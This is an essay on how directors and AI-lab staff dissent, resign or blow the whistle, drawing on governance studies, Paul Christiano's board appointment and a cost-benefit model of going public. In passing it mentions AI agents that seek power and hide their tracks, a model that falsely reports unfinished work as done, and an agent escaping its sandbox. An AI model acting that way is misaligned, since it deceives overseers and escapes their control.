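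Threatening directors with punishment can lead them to resign. A law that took effect in March 2020 raised penalties 17-fold for directors of Chinese companies that misreport their finances, according to *Exodus* (Beneish, Lu and colleagues, 2022). Yang reports in *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice*, a more recent account of this research, that resignations became more frequent, particularly at companies that were more likely to misreport and among directors who cared more about their reputations. Many of those who resigned had first dissented over financial reporting. Lawsuits against AI developers' directors might likewise make some more willing to dissent but lead the most careful ones to resign.

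### Why so few people resign in protest

Securities law requires listed American companies to disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement, but they hardly ever report one. In *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, Eckstein and Granov examined more than 54,000 filings by S&P 500 companies from 2016 to 2024. Companies attributed only four of 3,825 resignations to a disagreement. The public already knew about those four conflicts, so the filings revealed little.

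Most of these 3,821 people probably retired, moved or took other jobs, rather than leaving angry and keeping quiet. The count also includes senior executives, whose disagreements companies don't have to disclose in the same way. But some silences look suspicious. Meta reported no disagreement when Peter Thiel left its board in 2022, but journalists later wrote that he had clashed with Mark Zuckerberg over the company's plans for virtual reality.

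An earlier study, *Boardroom Brawls* by Anup Agrawal and Mark Chen, used disclosures of this kind to examine directors' disputes. It therefore covers only disclosed disputes, which are unlikely to be typical.

Eckstein and Granov give several reasons for the silence. Directors often hold shares that would lose value if they protested, and they don't want to hurt colleagues they like. They may also fear being sued. In two cases in 2013, Delaware's Court of Chancery suggested that directors who suspect serious wrongdoing might breach their duties if they resign and leave the company in the hands of the suspects. A director of an AI developer should therefore get legal advice before resigning and keep a record of what they did to fix the problem.

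Eckstein and Granov also argue that other companies see protesters as troublemakers and won't appoint them. This seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues, who found that dissenters gained board seats. Both could be right, since the studies cover different countries, and a company looking for a careful director may prefer someone who votes no and stays over someone who walks out.

Public officials behave much like directors. For their book *Resignation in Protest* (1975), the political scientist Edward Weisband and the lawyer Thomas Franck studied senior American officials who resigned between 1900 and 1970. Fewer than one in ten protested publicly. Those who did rarely returned to high office, whereas British ministers could protest, keep their seats in Parliament and hope for another job in government. AI researchers are in some ways more like the British ministers, because a competitor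 may hire them within weeks. That may help explain why public resignations have become so common in their industry.

### Internal reports and exposed frauds

Private dissent is harder to study, but the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained more than a million internal reports from a firm that runs whistleblowing hotlines for American companies. They found that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less to settle them.

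Hotlines may prevent trouble by letting managers fix problems early. But well-run companies may be better at encouraging reports and at obeying the law, so the study can't prove that the reports caused the difference. Most of these reports also concerned everyday matters, such as harassment or theft, which managers can usually fix without giving up a product. Still, the finding should worry any director who is reassured by a lack of reports. If a developer with thousands of employees receives no safety reports for a year, its staff may not trust the system.

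*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than either auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was public, the employee was fired, quit under pressure or had their job significantly changed.

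Money made a large difference. In healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. AI staff who warn of a danger usually have no such reward. Fraud is also easier to prove than a risk, because an investigator can compare the accounts with the bank statements. A researcher who thinks a model might one day deceive its developer has no evidence that is as simple to check.

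Together, the studies give staff good reason to object sincerely and early inside the company, and to expect trouble if they go outside it. They also suggest that when insiders lose a vote, most of the pressure on the company comes from people who had no part in the vote.

### The argument over Paul Christiano

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. The next day Paul Christiano, whose fears were similar to Coxon's, published his reasons for joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its SSC.

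Christiano thought there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI, which he put at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He warned that these numbers were subjective, not the output of a model. He thought AI might soon automate AI research, so that each improvement would speed up the next. He also worried that training agents to get as much reward as possible could motivate them to seek power and cover their tracks. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

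He joined because a single developer can still strengthen its safeguards, slow down when necessary and share evidence about the risks, and he believed that OpenAI could significantly reduce the danger by doing so. He described his decision as "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and asked the world to judge all developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The OpenAI Foundation presented him as an independent voice and said that its governance was stronger with people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions.

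Christiano's decision to join the board started an argument among AI safety researchers online. One critic, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, was sad and disappointed, and resigned from Constellation, an AI safety research centre where Christiano's ideas are influential. The critic argued that AI companies had captured much of the safety movement, and that resisting them had to start with talking honestly about what they were doing. The critic thought Christiano had in effect agreed not to do this by joining the board, and added that working with OpenAI had in the past led safety researchers, including both of them, to behave with less integrity.

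A second commenter saw nothing wrong with some thoughtful people joining powerful institutions and giving up part of their public voice while others stay independent. Someone else asked why people should have to choose. Another commenter thought technical work at OpenAI was unethical but serving on its board was defensible, and trusted Christiano to resign and explain why if necessary.

Commenters also discussed Christiano's tone, which they understood he had softened because he was now a director. One found this funny, given that newspapers had just put rogue AI agents on their front pages. Another replied that people normally make such compromises when they join a board, and that the statement was stark compared with his earlier writing, perhaps because he now thought the danger was closer. The press didn't treat the statement as mild. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough,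 warns of catastrophic risks*, reported it as a warning about OpenAI, though Christiano had written about the whole industry.

The most awkward question came from a commenter who asked whether Christiano had signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2021. He said that he had signed the company's standard one and hadn't said so publicly before. He explained the history at length, and added that he had held no OpenAI shares when he joined the US government's standards agency and still held none. One commenter thought his silence was a concern for anyone trying to predict whether he would blow the whistle, but found his explanation reasonable.

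The critic has a good point about the agreement, because for years people who relied on Christiano's views of OpenAI didn't know he had promised not to criticise it. His opening statement is evidence on the other side, since a man the company had silenced wouldn't have announced on arrival that it wasn't on track. But criticising an industry is easier than criticising a colleague's decision to release a particular model, and as a director he has to keep the details of such decisions secret.

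The Chinese studies found that directors with ties to management dissent less and directors with a strong outside reputation dissent more. Christiano fits both descriptions, since he used to work at OpenAI and few people in AI safety have a stronger reputation. The critic may be right that Christiano will say less in public. Whether that is a bad trade-off depends on what he can achieve on the committee, which has already delayed models, according to its chair. He could improve the trade-off by saying now what he would do if OpenAI released a model over the committee's objection.

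### A simple model of the choice

Christiano and Coxon each had to decide whether public criticism was worth more than a place inside. A little arithmetic can make this kind of choice clearer. Let p1 be the chance that private dissent changes the decision, and p2 the chance that public dissent does. V is the value of changing the decision. Going public also adds a chance, q, of losing access to the company, and A is the value of that access for future decisions. Going public now beats staying private if

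(p2 − p1)V > qA.

The left side is the expected gain from speaking publicly, and the right side is the expected loss of future influence.

Suppose a researcher thinks private dissent has a 10% chance of changing a decision and public dissent has a 30% chance. Changing the decision is worth 100 points, and going public adds an 80% chance of losing access. These numbers are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones precisely. The expected gain from going public is (0.3 − 0.1) × 100, or 20 points. If access is worth 20 points, the expected loss is 0.8 × 20, or 16, so the researcher should go public. If access is worth 30, the expected loss is 24, so the researcher should stay private. The two options are equal when access is worth 25 points.

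With access worth 20 points, going public is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 26%. A researcher who guessed 30% when the truth was 25% would make the wrong choice, and few people can tell a 25% chance from a 30% one.

Access is worth much more to a new director who will vote on many releases than to someone who has run out of new things to say. Before he left, Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leaders on preparing for advanced AI, had "already told executives and the board" a fair amount about the gaps he saw, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*. Someone who is leaving anyway has no access left to lose, so q is close to zero and even a small advantage from going public is enough to justify it.

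The formula's result also changes once managers have said no. The researcher whose access is worth 30 points should at first stay private. If managers refuse and clearly won't reconsider, p1 falls to zero. Going public then has an expected gain of 30 points against a loss of 24, so the researcher should speak out. If the private attempt doesn't spoil the public one, trying them in that order has a 37% chance of success, compared with 30% for going straight to the public. But waiting for managers to answer is a mistake if the model will be on sale before they do.

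### What the formula leaves out

As Hirschman argued, a credible threat to leave can make private dissent more effective. The threat works only if the researcher means it, and it can backfire if it sounds like blackmail. Saying "I couldn't stay if we did this" once, calmly, is safer than repeating it at every meeting.

Allies can increase either chance. If three team leads sign a memo, managers can't easily blame one person's temperament. Public dissent can also reveal unknown allies, since people often hide an opinion until they learn that others share it. Mowshowitz, in *AI #185*, calls this a preference cascade. In his view, people had already begun to admit that AI might kill everyone, and Coxon's resignation greatly sped this up. A researcher who asks around first may find that many colleagues are ready to speak up, or that no one else is worried.

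The formula includes lost influence but not the harm to the dissenter. Losing a salary, a visa or friends can be a good enough reason to stay private, particularly for someone with a family to support. The law may also make one route much safer than another, since some statutes protect a report to an attorney general but not the same disclosure to a newspaper.

The formula also assumes that the dissenter is right. Suppose the researcher is only 70% sure that the model is dangerous, and that stopping a safe model would do 40 points of harm. Changing the decision is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 40 = 58 points instead of 100. The gain from going public falls from 20 points to 11.6, and the researcher should keep the dissent private even if access is worth only 20 points. Private dissent is also a way to find out who is wrong at little risk, because colleagues may have evidence that the dissenter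 hasn't seen.

Staying private also has a drawback that grows over time. A person who stays quiet through one bad decision after another may keep their access, which is valuable only if they eventually use it, but lose the trust of everyone outside. Christiano's critic had a similar worry.

### An order of escalation

For most disputes, it makes sense to start with the steps that have the fewest drawbacks and leave the others available. In the earlier hypothetical, an OpenAI researcher discovers three weeks before launch that a new model's output sometimes describes work as finished when it was never done.

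1. Write the objection down. One page is enough for the test result, the harm it could cause, how confident the researcher is and what evidence would change their mind. It should go to someone who can act on it, such as an approver of the safety case.

2. Make a specific request with a deadline. "Please take this seriously" is easy to accept and ignore. "Please don't approve the launch until the false reports are no more common than in the current model, and let me know by Thursday" needs an answer. The date should leave time for the later steps.

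3. Put the dissent on record. If managers refuse, the researcher can ask them to attach the objection and their reply to the safety case. A director can use the minutes, and an advisory council can take a vote and send the result in writing, which OpenAI's well-being council is not known to have done over adult mode.

4. Go to the board. The researcher should send the SSC the original page, the managers' answer and one question that the directors can put to them. Colleagues who agree should sign. An outside adviser can write to the committee too, though it has no duty to reply.

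5. Go to an authority. A state attorney general or the EU's AI Office may be able to demand documents that a journalist can't get. The researcher should see a lawyer before this step.

6. Make a public statement. It should name the decision, ask for something the company could do, and include at least one claim that outsiders can check. It should leave out trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker. The researcher should already have decided whether to resign.

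In an emergency, such as an agent breaking out of its sandbox, whoever notices should use the stop button or call the person who has one, and write the memo afterwards. When time is short, as it was on the evening before the Challenger launch, a dissenter should send the same page to the manager, the head of safety and the board at the same time, rather than one after another, and tell each of them who else has it.

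It also makes sense to avoid reporting a concern to anyone whose own conduct is the problem. An employee who thinks the chief executive is misleading the board should go to an independent director, preferably with first-hand evidence. Someone who has found a likely crime, or who fears that managers will destroy evidence, should see a lawyer and consider going to an authority before complaining internally. California's law doesn't require staff to report to the company first.

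Going public early is hardest to justify, because the dissenter can't take it back. It can be right when people face serious harm within days and neither the board nor any authority will act in time. It can also be right when the dispute is over a policy the company has already announced, as with Zoë Hitzig's objection to advertising, because the critic can make the argument without revealing secrets. Even then, a short private warning usually has little downside, and the company may correct an error in the criticism that would have embarrassed the critic.

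The researcher doesn't have to go through every step. If managers produce a good test showing that the false reports came from a broken measuring tool, the researcher should withdraw the objection in writing, which will make people take the next one more seriously.
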